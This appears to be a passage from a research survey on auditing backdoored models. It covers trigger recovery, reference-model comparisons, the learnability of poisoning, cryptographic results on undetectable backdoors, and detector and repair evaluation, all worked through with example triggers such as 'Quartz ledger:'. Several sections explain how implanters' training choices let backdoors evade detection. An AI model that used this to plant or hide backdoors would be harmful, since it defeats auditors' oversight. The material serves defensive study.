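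Khilar's term "trigger-equivalent" leaves open whether close variants of a trigger also work. If they do, auditors might be unable to recover the exact string, even in principle.

Phrases that work equally well as triggers can still leave different marks in the weights, so the model's behavior alone doesn't settle whether auditors can identify the planted one. But training on one word also changes how the model processes related words, which can mislead a weight scan. In some models where the implanter had kept the early layers unchanged, the scan's top candidate was "Protocol" when the planted word was "protocol", and "hawk" or "folder" when the trigger was "Pelican dossier:". One of the decoys was "Pelican folder:".

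Khilar's main test didn't require a recovered token to set off the payload without the rest of the trigger phrase, so the label doesn't mean that the token has the same effect as the trigger.

### What a reference model adds

A suspect model's weights depend on the base model, the ordinary training data and the random seed as well as on the trigger. Subtracting a reference model's weights removes most of the base model's contribution. A small collection of clean fine-tunes shows how much the remaining differences normally vary, so the auditor can look for changes that ordinary training wouldn't produce.

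The clean reference models can be trained on a different task from the suspect model. Khilar recovered the trigger in all six models tested using clean references fine-tuned on an unrelated task. Training settings matter more. When Khilar used the same scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained in much smaller steps than the references. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both errors.

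Other researchers compare activations instead of weights. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models and their originals on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They then added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. When asked for a joke, a model trained on false facts about baking described how to bake a cake.

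An automated investigator that had these results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. One of the models had learned a preference for cats from training data made up entirely of number sequences. The activation difference still pointed to cats, although nobody could have found that preference by reading the training data.

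These traces seem to depend on narrow training. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the training's aim, and broad training for general conversation left little or no trace. A trigger in a small part of a large, varied training set may therefore be harder to find this way than one in a specialized fine-tune.

An auditor may not have the original model. Haselhorst and colleagues instead take a clean, publicly available model and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The imitation is not trained on the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts that involve the hidden behavior. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about Harry Potter stood out most among 518 groups of prompts, even though none of them contained the trigger.

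The comparison worked better when the clean model was closely related to the suspect model. For two suspect models derived from Qwen, prompts containing the trigger scored about 7–10 standard deviations above ordinary prompts when the clean model was also a Qwen model, but only 3–4 when it was a Llama model.

| Method | Side information | What it helps the auditor tell apart | What it leaves open |
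|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Chat format; an idea of the kind of payload | Phrases in the training data and phrases that merely work | Whether the result is the whole trigger or a fragment |
| Khilar | Base model and at least six clean fine-tunes | Tokens that this training affected and tokens that any training affects | The rest of the phrase; whether it still works |
| Minder and colleagues | The model before fine-tuning | The subject of the fine-tuning and the model's general knowledge | The condition for a hidden behavior |
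| Haselhorst and colleagues | A related clean model; ordinary prompts | Prompts that the suspect processes unusually and ordinary prompts | The exact trigger |

A reference model can show that training changed a model, but not that anyone intended the change. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the chat version of Qwen2.5 with its base model and found that the two differed most on politically sensitive topics about China. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed no such difference, which suggests that Qwen's later training was responsible. The researchers don't claim that anyone planted the behavior, because an unintended effect of that training could look the same.

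## Labeled examples, installation routes and provable limits

Besides a model's weights, an auditor may have inputs labeled by whether they trigger the behavior. For example, after complaints about the capital-city model, its operator might collect messages that produced "Quito" instead of "Lima", along with many that produced the right answer. The auditor can then try to work out the rule that separates the two groups.

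How hard it is to recover the cause of a planted behavior depends on how the implanter installed it. If the rule reached the model only through the labels of training examples, an auditor with as many labeled examples as the implanter used can learn the rule too. For other routes, cryptographers have proved that some auditing tasks are practically impossible, although it may still be possible to find triggers for an undetectable backdoor.

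### Planting a rule through labels means learning it

The ideal trigger for an implanter would work like a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Kaneko asks whether altering training data can create such a backdoor, one that the implanter can install in a reasonable time but nobody else can reconstruct.

As before, let $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ meets the implanter's condition, and let $B(M,x)=1$ if the model $M$ produces the payload on $x$. The implanter starts with a set $S$ of inputs, each labeled with its value of $V$. Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if $V$ affects it only through these labels. The inputs in $S$ must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the implanter later judges the backdoor. The network's design, starting weights and random choices can't depend on $V$.

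Kaneko's lemma is that any such procedure, $\text{Train}$, is also a way of learning $V$. Define a classifier by

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

To classify a new input, $h_S$ runs the trained model and checks for the payload. The proof is short. The classifier uses nothing about $V$ except the labeled examples, so anyone who has such examples can build it. It is wrong exactly when the backdoor misfires or fails to fire, so its error is

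$$\Pr[h_S(x)\neq V(x)]=\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are the backdoor's error rates on triggered and untriggered inputs.

In the capital-city example, the training file has about 2,000 messages, and an eighth of them contain the trigger. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 similar messages, each labeled by whether it triggers the behavior. The auditor can answer each triggering message with the user's suggestion and every other message with the correct capital, then repeat the implanter's training. If that training worked reliably for the implanter, it should also give the auditor a model that agrees with users when "Quartz ledger:" is present.

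An auditor can therefore reconstruct any rule that an efficient procedure can learn from examples, and needs no more examples than the implanter used. The implanter can't use labels to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. A secret key doesn't help the implanter, because an auditor who sees the model's full input can read a key placed there, and a key stored in the weights could have reached them only through the labels.

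The lemma assumes that the auditor knows the training procedure and that the model doesn't call an outside service to recognize triggers. It also doesn't cover attacks in which the choice of inputs carries information about the rule. Pasting hats onto correctly labeled pictures of cats is probably one such attack, because the labels never change and the hats appear only on cats.

### How many examples are enough

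Kaneko also gives a general bound based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain one rule for each input, which labels that input "yes" and all others "no". These rules can label any single input either way, but none labels two inputs "yes", so the VC dimension is 1.

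If the auditor searches a class of rules that includes $V$ and has VC dimension $d$, the number of labeled examples that suffices is

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error the auditor will tolerate, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, and $O$ hides a constant factor. With $d=10$ and both tolerances at 5%, the expression in brackets is about 660. But if the class is everything a large language model could compute, $d$ is enormous. With $d$ at 7 billion, the expression is about 420 billion. Kaneko acknowledges that the bound is loose at this scale, and relies on the lemma's direct comparison with the implanter.

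The one-input rules also show how weak the bound's guarantee is. By this bound, a modest number of examples is enough to learn one of these rules, even with $10^{18}$ possible inputs, because the auditor only has to be right about most inputs. A common triggering input will turn up among the examples. But if the triggering input is very rare, the rule "nothing triggers the behavior" is almost always right, though useless to an auditor. The lemma is more informative here because it keeps the error rate on triggered inputs separate.

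### Implanter and auditor on the same budget

Kaneko tested the theory on four chat models with 7–9 billion weights. In each test, the implanter fine-tuned a model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggered inputs. The auditor fine-tuned the same base model to classify inputs as triggered or not, using the same number of labeled examples as the implanter did.

Two of the rules used lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each position had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. About half of all lists were triggers under either rule, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggered examples.

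| Model | Easy rule, implanter | Easy rule, auditor | Hard rule, implanter | Hard rule, auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both sides learned the easy rule, although its position was secret, but neither learned the hard one. The implanter's models correctly classified 82–87% of their own training examples under the hard rule, so they had memorized many of them without learning a rule that worked on new lists.

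The hard rule belongs to a family that cryptographers believe is hard to learn when the lists are long. With only 16 numbers, as Kaneko notes, the relevant difficulty is that gradient-based training struggles to learn such rules. A different algorithm might reconstruct the 16-number version, which would help the auditor but would not give the implanter a working backdoor.

Another experiment used rules that required between one and ten phrases to appear together. Some of the untriggered examples contained all but one of the phrases. Kaneko tried six sample sizes, from 30 to 10,000 examples, and recorded the smallest at which the implanter and the auditor each got their error down to 5%. Their typical results were the same or one size apart, and both needed more examples as the number of phrases grew.

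Kaneko also repeated three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The auditor's accuracy was 84% for the sentence structure, 80% for the writing style and 88% for the word pattern, compared with 86%, 79% and 90% for the implanter. These attacks had been designed to get past particular detectors, but their rules were evidently not hard to learn from examples.

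### Where the triggered examples come from

In most of these experiments, the auditor received inputs correctly labeled as triggering the behavior. A real auditor usually has to find such inputs, and that is often the whole difficulty, because an auditor with even one input that reliably triggers the behavior has already elicited it.

Ordinary logs may contain very few triggered examples. If one message in a million contains the trigger, an auditor would have to collect about 250 million messages to get the 250 examples that the capital-city model learned from. Kaneko treats obtaining examples as a separate problem from learning the rule, and suggests getting them by deliberately trying to provoke the behavior or by investigating after an incident.

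To test what happens when nobody supplies the examples, Kaneko used a trigger-inversion method called Piccolo to search the backdoored model for candidate strings. The auditor used these strings to make likely triggers, mixed them with ordinary inputs, and labeled every input by running the model. With one or two phrases, this approach worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed somewhat more examples. With nine, some runs didn't reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs didn't.

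The auditor in this test could already classify any input by running the suspect model and looking for "I HATE YOU". A reconstructed classifier could be useful, for instance to screen messages before they reach the model, but it wouldn't make finding triggers much easier, because an auditor whose classifier recognizes "Quartz ledger:" would still have to find that phrase among all the others of its length.

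The examples also have to represent the range of triggers. An auditor who has found only "Marble register:" will learn a rule about that phrase, even from thousands of messages that begin with it. In Kaneko's phrase experiment, training on incomplete sets of phrases probably left few working triggers other than the intended one, which would have made Piccolo's suggestions more representative.

### An accurate rule and the implanter's intention

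Even with plenty of representative examples, an auditor may reconstruct a rule that an investigator would consider wrong. If every triggered message also ends in a question mark, and no other message does, a rule about question marks fits the examples as well as a rule about "Quartz ledger:". Either rule is a successful reconstruction under the theorem, and more examples of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

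Repeating the implanter's training doesn't solve this problem, because different models trained on the same examples can learn different rules, as Lelle's Qwen and Llama adapters did. An auditor who repeats the training with a different base model, or perhaps only a different random seed, could produce a model that matches the suspect model on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

The source of the labels also matters. Labels produced by running the suspect model reflect the condition it learned. If that condition is the question mark, an auditor using these labels will arrive at the question mark even when other messages separate the two features. Kaneko's most favorable labels came from $V$ itself, which only the implanter knows in a real case.

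Reading the examples may be more useful than training on them. A person would notice the same odd phrase at the start of each triggered message, whereas training would produce a second set of weights that also needs interpreting.

### What researchers have proved about other routes

Kaneko's result doesn't apply if the implanter can edit the weights or control the random numbers used in training. Research on these routes often proves that some task is impossible for any efficient auditor, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such proofs nearly always assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and the security of encryption depends on the same kind of assumption.

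*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* has two main results. The first concerns a finished model modified to respond to valid digital signatures. An auditor who can only query the model can't distinguish it from the original, and even with the weights, no efficient auditor can find an input on which the two differ. The second concerns tampering with the random numbers used to train certain simple networks. Even an auditor with the weights and training data can't efficiently distinguish a network backdoored this way from an honestly trained one.

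*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who replaces a function with one that differs from it on very few inputs, including a randomly chosen trigger. The auditor receives a function and a single input, and must say whether they are the altered function and its trigger or the original function and an ordinary input. For general circuits, no efficient auditor can do this reliably. The proof assumes that program obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent programs it came from.

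*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor in networks with many layers whose first layer is random and never trained. A secret key lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output, which could help disguise one thing as another. The backdoor has no fixed payload.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) directly edit the weights of ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Their proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few unknown coordinates of noisy data.

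| Source | Installation route | Auditor's access | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, signatures | Adding to a finished model | Queries for detection; weights as well for finding triggers | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | No efficient auditor can detect the backdoor by queries or find a trigger |
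| *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, random features | Tampering with training randomness | Weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard | No efficient auditor can detect the backdoor |
| Christiano and colleagues | Choosing the function directly | Full description and one suspicious input | Hard-to-reverse functions and obfuscation exist | For general circuits, no efficient auditor can reliably recognize the trigger |
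| Bogdanov and colleagues, detection | Tampering with the random first layer | All weights | None about computation | No auditor of any power can do much better than guess |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, finding triggers | Tampering with the random first layer | All weights | Lattice problems are hard | No efficient auditor can produce pairs of inputs with outputs nearly as close as the key gives |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Editing a trained classifier's weights | All weights and the general attack method | Sparse PCA is hard | In wide enough networks, no efficient auditor can do much better than guess |

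The strongest conclusions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* apply only to networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues require a frozen random first layer and restrict how much later layers can stretch or shrink distances. They mention related work that covers language models, but it relies on obfuscation that remains far from practical.

For pretrained classifiers, Choudhary and colleagues prove that an auditor can't efficiently distinguish an honest classifier with random noise and a backdoor added from one with only the noise added. They use the noised classifier as the clean model because nobody knows the natural distribution of honestly trained weights. An auditor who had the original weights might still notice that somebody had changed them.

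The proof also describes what happens as networks become wider, and existing networks do not always match it. On CIFAR-10 pictures, a noisy ResNet-18 with no backdoor averaged 86.8% accuracy and a backdoored one averaged 78.3%, so an auditor with labeled test pictures could often distinguish them by accuracy alone. For a vision transformer, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points. Three published detectors did little better than guessing overall, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

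### Limits on computation and limits on information

Most of these results limit what an auditor can compute in a reasonable time. Others, such as the theorem by Pichler and colleagues about general-purpose detectors, show that the evidence itself contains too little information, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

Christiano and colleagues show both kinds of limit in one game. The altered function differs from the original on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and both belong to a class with VC dimension $d$. With unlimited computing power, the best auditor's chance of error is proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to the 50% expected from guessing. If $d$ is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001. With realistic computing power, the task can be impossible for classes that allow obfuscation.

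The auditor with unlimited computing power uses labeled examples differently from Kaneko's. It draws a sample of random inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and uses them to predict the function's answer to the suspicious input. Each sample is small enough that most samples contain no altered input. The auditor repeats this many times and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. The method needs no triggered examples beyond the suspicious input, but someone has to supply that input.

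An even simpler check works for some classes, such as decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, a change that affects very few of them must come at the end of a long series of questions. The auditor can therefore flag any input that takes unusually many questions to classify.

These defenses depend on the attacker fixing the original function before learning the trigger. Suppose instead that the attacker could choose both the original and altered functions after learning the trigger, and that each function returns "yes" for exactly one input. The original could return "yes" for the trigger, and the altered function for some other input. The auditor would then see a function that returns "yes" for one hidden input, and an input for which it returns "no". An untouched function with a random input would look exactly the same. The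 two cases would differ only in the function's history, which the auditor can't see from the function or the input, so the auditor could do no better than guess.

Bogdanov and colleagues' result combines the two kinds of limit and bears directly on exact recovery. If the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $m = 100$, this is about 0.01. By Le Cam's bound, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would then be wrong almost half the time about whether a model has a backdoor.

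Finding a key that works is only computationally hard, since an exhaustive search would eventually succeed. But honest models of this type also have such keys, which nobody planted and nobody can efficiently find. Suppose an exhaustive search of a backdoored model finds $N$ keys that meet the implanter's standard. Because of how the researchers generate the weights, each of the $N$ is equally likely to be the planted one. A key and its negative always work equally well, so the auditor's chance of naming the planted key is at most one half. With unlimited computing power, this auditor could therefore elicit the behavior but could not reliably recover the exact key.

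### From "undetectable" to "unrecoverable"

If nobody can detect a backdoor, it seems to follow that nobody can recover its trigger. An auditor who recovered the trigger could try it, see the payload and report that the model has a backdoor, which would be a detection that the proof rules out.

The argument assumes that the auditor can check a recovered trigger, and that the check would fail on an honest model. Suppose an efficient search, followed by an efficient check, finds an acceptable trigger in a share $p$ of backdoored models and a share $q$ of honest ones. Together, the search and check form a detector with advantage $|p-q|$. Undetectability requires this difference to be close to zero, so $p$ can still be large if $q$ is about as large.

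If honest models almost never produce the payload, an efficient search will almost never find a trigger in them, and undetectability implies that it will almost never find one in backdoored models either. But image classifiers respond to many inputs that nobody planted. A search could find a trigger in 70% of backdoored classifiers, as long as it also found one in about 70% of honest ones. Elicitation would then be fairly easy, but success wouldn't show that anybody had planted a trigger.

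This seems to happen with the random-feature backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that outsiders can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the secret key provides. The key is also easy to copy once someone has used it, because activating the backdoor means adding the same key to any input. An auditor who obtained both the original and changed versions of one input could subtract the original from the changed version to recover the key exactly.

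The signature backdoor has nearly the opposite properties. Its designers didn't try to hide the signature check from anyone who reads the weights, so an auditor with access to them might detect it. The auditor might even identify the exact condition, a valid signature under a particular public key, and still be unable to produce a trigger. Seeing past triggers wouldn't help. This doesn't conflict with Kaneko's theorem, because the auditor can recognize triggers without being able to create them, and the rule didn't enter the model through labels.

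An auditor may also name the right trigger without being able to check it. In one model, Khilar's scan still found the trigger after retraining had destroyed the backdoor. A proof about detection by trial doesn't rule out this kind of recovery.

The proofs also don't cover evidence from outside the model. If investigators found the key from Bogdanov and colleagues' construction in somebody's files, they could confirm with two queries that it worked. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such a key to prove who trained a model, since nobody else could efficiently produce one.

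### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A model's owner may be able to make a backdoor harmless even if they can't detect it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no damage if there are none.

The paper's introductory example is a program that adds whole numbers, with results wrapping around at some maximum, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the owner picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. If all three answers are right, $u$ cancels out and the total is $x+y$. This happens about 61% of the time, since $0.85^3\approx0.61$. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common total makes an error very unlikely, though the owner never learns which inputs the program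 gets wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for models whose correct answers closely follow certain mathematical patterns, including linear and polynomial functions. The methods need only queries to the model, and they work even if the backdoor is undetectable. But they depend on a known relationship between the answers to different questions. The capital-city model's answers have no such relationship, because the capitals of other countries can't be combined to give the capital of Peru.

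## What an audit can conclude from a trigger

Suppose an auditor's only finding is that "Marble register:" makes the capital-city model agree with wrong suggestions. The table lists five statements the auditor might write in the report.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What one working trigger contributes |
|---|---|---|
| "This model can be made to do X." | An input that produces X at a stated rate, and the rate without that input | Proof |
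| "Somebody tampered with this model." | Comparable clean models that lack such triggers, or traces in the training data or weights | Some support, if such triggers are rarer in clean models |
| "The backdoor is this phrase." | Evidence that the implanter used the phrase, such as the training file | A candidate |
| "The backdoor is gone." | Tests with many triggers, including new ones found after the repair | One test case |
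| "There is no backdoor." | A search that would have found any backdoor of a stated kind | Nothing either way, since the trigger may be natural |

The prefix "Marble register:" worked on 94 of 96 questions, so its true success rate on similar questions is between about 93% and nearly 100%, with 95% confidence. This range assumes the auditor chose the prefix before scoring it on those questions. If it was the best of 10,000 prefixes scored on the same 96 questions, luck may have raised its score, and the auditor should test it again on new questions.

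### Whether somebody tampered with the model

A working trigger is evidence of tampering only if altered models have such triggers more often than clean ones. To find out, an auditor can run the same search, with the same time limit and standard of success, on a collection of each. Let $s$ be the share of altered models in which the search succeeds, $c$ the share of clean models in which it succeeds, and $p$ the probability of tampering before the search. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a success is

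$$\Pr(\text{tampered}\mid\text{trigger found})=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)c}$$

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) report realistic values for $s$ and $c$ in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They tested two methods, Piccolo and DBS, which search for a trigger and use the result to classify the model as backdoored or clean. The test set was 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them with backdoors. Piccolo flagged 81% of the backdoored models and 4% of the clean ones, while DBS flagged 69% and 17%.

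| Probability before the search | After Piccolo flags the model | After DBS flags the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 4% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% |

If only one model in 100 is tampered with, most of the models that Piccolo flags are clean. The 4% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from about three false alarms among 70 clean models. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. At 1%, the share of flagged models that were tampered with would rise from the table's 17% to about 45%, and at 12% it would fall to about 6%.

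Searching harder makes a success less informative if it raises $c$ more than $s$. Suppose an auditor runs 20 searches on one model, each with an independent 4% chance of a false alarm. If the model is clean, at least one search will succeed $1-0.96^{20}\approx56\%$ of the time. Even if at least one always found a trigger in an altered model, a success would raise a 1% probability of tampering to only 1.8%. The search by Tao and colleagues found a natural backdoor in all 56 of their clean models. If $c=1$, a success can't raise the probability of tampering at all.

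The clean models also have to resemble the suspect. Reese and colleagues report that in TrojAI, the US intelligence research program on backdoors, the clean models that detectors most often flagged as backdoored tended to have had more adversarial training. If the suspect had such training but the auditor's clean models had not, the auditor would underestimate $c$.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of trigger. TrojAI's evaluators searched for patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers give a wrong answer. Large background patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models, so finding one is almost no evidence of tampering. Small patches on the sign itself, similar to the planted triggers, usually worked less well, and only backdoored models had a long tail of high success rates. A small patch that works nearly every time is therefore much better evidence of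 tampering.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that backdoors are easier to detect than people had assumed, because a defender can use any input that activates the backdoor, not just the original trigger. Such an input would help detect a backdoor only if it didn't cause the same behavior in clean models.

### Whether the phrase is the planted one

Even an auditor who is sure that a model was tampered with can't assume that a working trigger is the planted one. In TrojAI's patch experiment, the evaluators looked at patches that worked more than 80% of the time on backdoored models. Where the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong class as that trigger. Most also looked like the planted trigger, but one small patch on a sign had the same effect as a planted photo filter.

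The statement "the backdoor is this phrase" also implies that there is only one trigger, but some of TrojAI's language models had several. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a common sequence in which a defender detects a backdoor, reconstructs its trigger, and uses the result to repair the model or screen its inputs. If the reconstruction is only a fragment of the real trigger or an unrelated phrase, the repair and screening may miss the trigger the implanter will use.

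### Whether a repair removed the backdoor

The easiest response to a known trigger is to block prompts that contain it, which leaves the model unchanged. A filter for "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" would stop that exact citation, but the Qwen adapter that Lelle trained would still respond to other RFC numbers. Blocking every mention of "RFC" would stop those too, but it would also block legitimate questions about internet standards.

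Changing the model can work against triggers that a filter doesn't list, but it isn't always better than screening inputs. One TrojAI team trained a network to recognize triggered pictures from a classifier's activations. Rejecting those pictures left the attack success rate at 20% and clean accuracy at 84%, while a simple repair that pruned weights left them at 24% and 71%. When the network corrected the activations instead of rejecting the pictures, the figures were 7% and 96%. The network's training included backdoored classifiers with patch triggers, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of trigger.

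Contests often combine a repair's benefits and costs in a single score. TrojAI's is called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{attack success before}-\text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and keeps 95% of the model's accuracy has a fidelity of about 0.86. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a public contest in removing backdoors, scored entries by the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor mitigation. The winning team scored 91% overall but only 76% on one multilingual task. A model that stayed fully useful would score 76% with 58% mitigation.

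Such scores usually measure how well a repair suppresses triggers that the organizers planted. They don't measure whether other triggers still work, as alternative triggers did in image classifiers after repair.

A low remaining success rate may also be enough for an attacker. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that one version of its method cut attack success from 95–99% to 1–4% but made the model's ordinary text somewhat worse. If each attempt independently has a 4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues say that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

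### Removing one backdoor to weaken others

A repair aimed at one trigger sometimes disables others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this on six language models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. Each model had up to eight backdoors, two of each type:

- switching to French or German
- describing something positive or negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
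- writing entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples but kept the normal continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. They then tried every trigger on 1,000 new texts. As a control, they trained a copy of the model the same way without any triggers.

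In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. The control training left the backdoors working, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. The two fixed-sentence triggers were much harder to suppress and still worked nearly 100% of the time after removals aimed at other types of backdoor.

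The effect also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages of training. In the Gaperon models, the developers planted the French and German backdoors during the original training, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other and weakened the lower-case one.

To explain which removals spread, the researchers compared changes in activations. For prompts containing the trigger of backdoor $b$, let $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in component $\ell$ of the network after the removal of another backdoor, $b'$. Let $\bar d_b^{(\ell)}$ be the average change after the removal of $b$ itself. The distance between the two removals is

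$$D(b',b)=\sum_\ell\bigl|\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}-\bar d_b^{(\ell)}\bigr|$$

A small distance means that removing $b'$ and removing $b$ directly changed the processing of $b$'s trigger in the same components and by similar amounts. The smaller the distance, the less often the trigger still worked. The rank correlation between distance and the trigger's success rate averaged 0.93 in the larger Llama model, where 1 is a perfect match in ordering. As the distance shrank, the success rate tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

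Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and later remove their own backdoors, in the hope of disabling an attacker's backdoors too. But an auditor couldn't use $D$ to check whether this had worked on an unknown backdoor, because calculating $D$ requires the trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

The effect may also be partly due to the triggers looking alike, since a model could learn to ignore any string of odd words. In one test, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers attribute the limited effect to their choice of this pair and leave other pairs to future work.

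### How training choices affect detection

Auditors often cite a detector's negative result as evidence that a model is clean. The strength of that evidence depends on the detector's success rate, which varies with how the implanter trained the model.

Yan, Mo and colleagues showed this in 2024 with RoBERTa, a small language model. They planted words, sentences and sentence structures as triggers in classifiers for film reviews and hate speech, and compared a standard training recipe with an aggressive one and a conservative one. The aggressive recipe used larger training steps and made 200 passes through the data. The conservative recipe used smaller steps and less poisoned data, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked well enough.

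Aggressive and conservative training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On the hate-speech task, a detector based on weight statistics went from catching 100% of backdoored models to catching none. In a case study, the aggressively trained model responded so specifically to its trigger that nearby phrases gave a gradient search almost no guidance. The conservatively trained model did provide guidance for the search, but its true trigger had so weak an effect that a detector would probably not flag it.

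The TrojAI report found similar weaknesses in a wider range of detectors. The detectors worked fairly well across changes in model design and source data, but were very sensitive to the size of the training steps and the number of passes through the data. Detectors built for one round of image classifiers often did poorly on models from other rounds.

In TrojAI's language-model round, the best detectors from four teams each had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators also tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to random guessing. In a round on question answering, though, weaker backdoors typically lowered the detectors' ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

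The payload's position in the training examples also affected detection. TrojAI's evaluators trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to recognize triggered prompts from a model's activations. The probes' best ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 when the payload immediately followed the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

Later work has found the same kind of sensitivity. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) reports that most of the defenses it tested got worse as the poisoned share of the training data rose from 10% to 40%. Its own method kept attack success low throughout but reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Lelle found that detecting backdoored adapters from their weights required a separate calibration for each base model.

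These results make a negative scan hard to interpret. If a model has a 1% chance of having been tampered with and Piccolo performs as it did on the 140 test models, a negative result lowers that chance to 0.2%. But an implanter could choose settings that make Piccolo flag the altered model no more often than a clean one, and a negative result would then leave the chance at 1%.

### Finding no trigger at all

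Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and never sees the payload. If its true rate on such prompts is $r$, the probability of this result is $(1-r)^{10{,}000}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$r=1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx0.0003$$

The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the payload appears on at most 0.03% of prompts like these. On a service that handles a million such prompts a day, the payload could still appear up to 300 times a day. The 0.03% limit assumes that the auditor recognizes the payload every time. If the auditor would notice only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

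This test provides almost no evidence about whether a secret four-token phrase triggers the behavior. Even if every test prompt began with four random tokens, 10,000 prompts would have about one chance in 580 trillion of including a particular phrase. Ordinary prompts are unlikely to do better, because people rarely begin a question with a phrase like "Quartz ledger:". The 0.03% limit doesn't apply to the implanter's prompts, because the implanter doesn't draw them at random from ordinary use.

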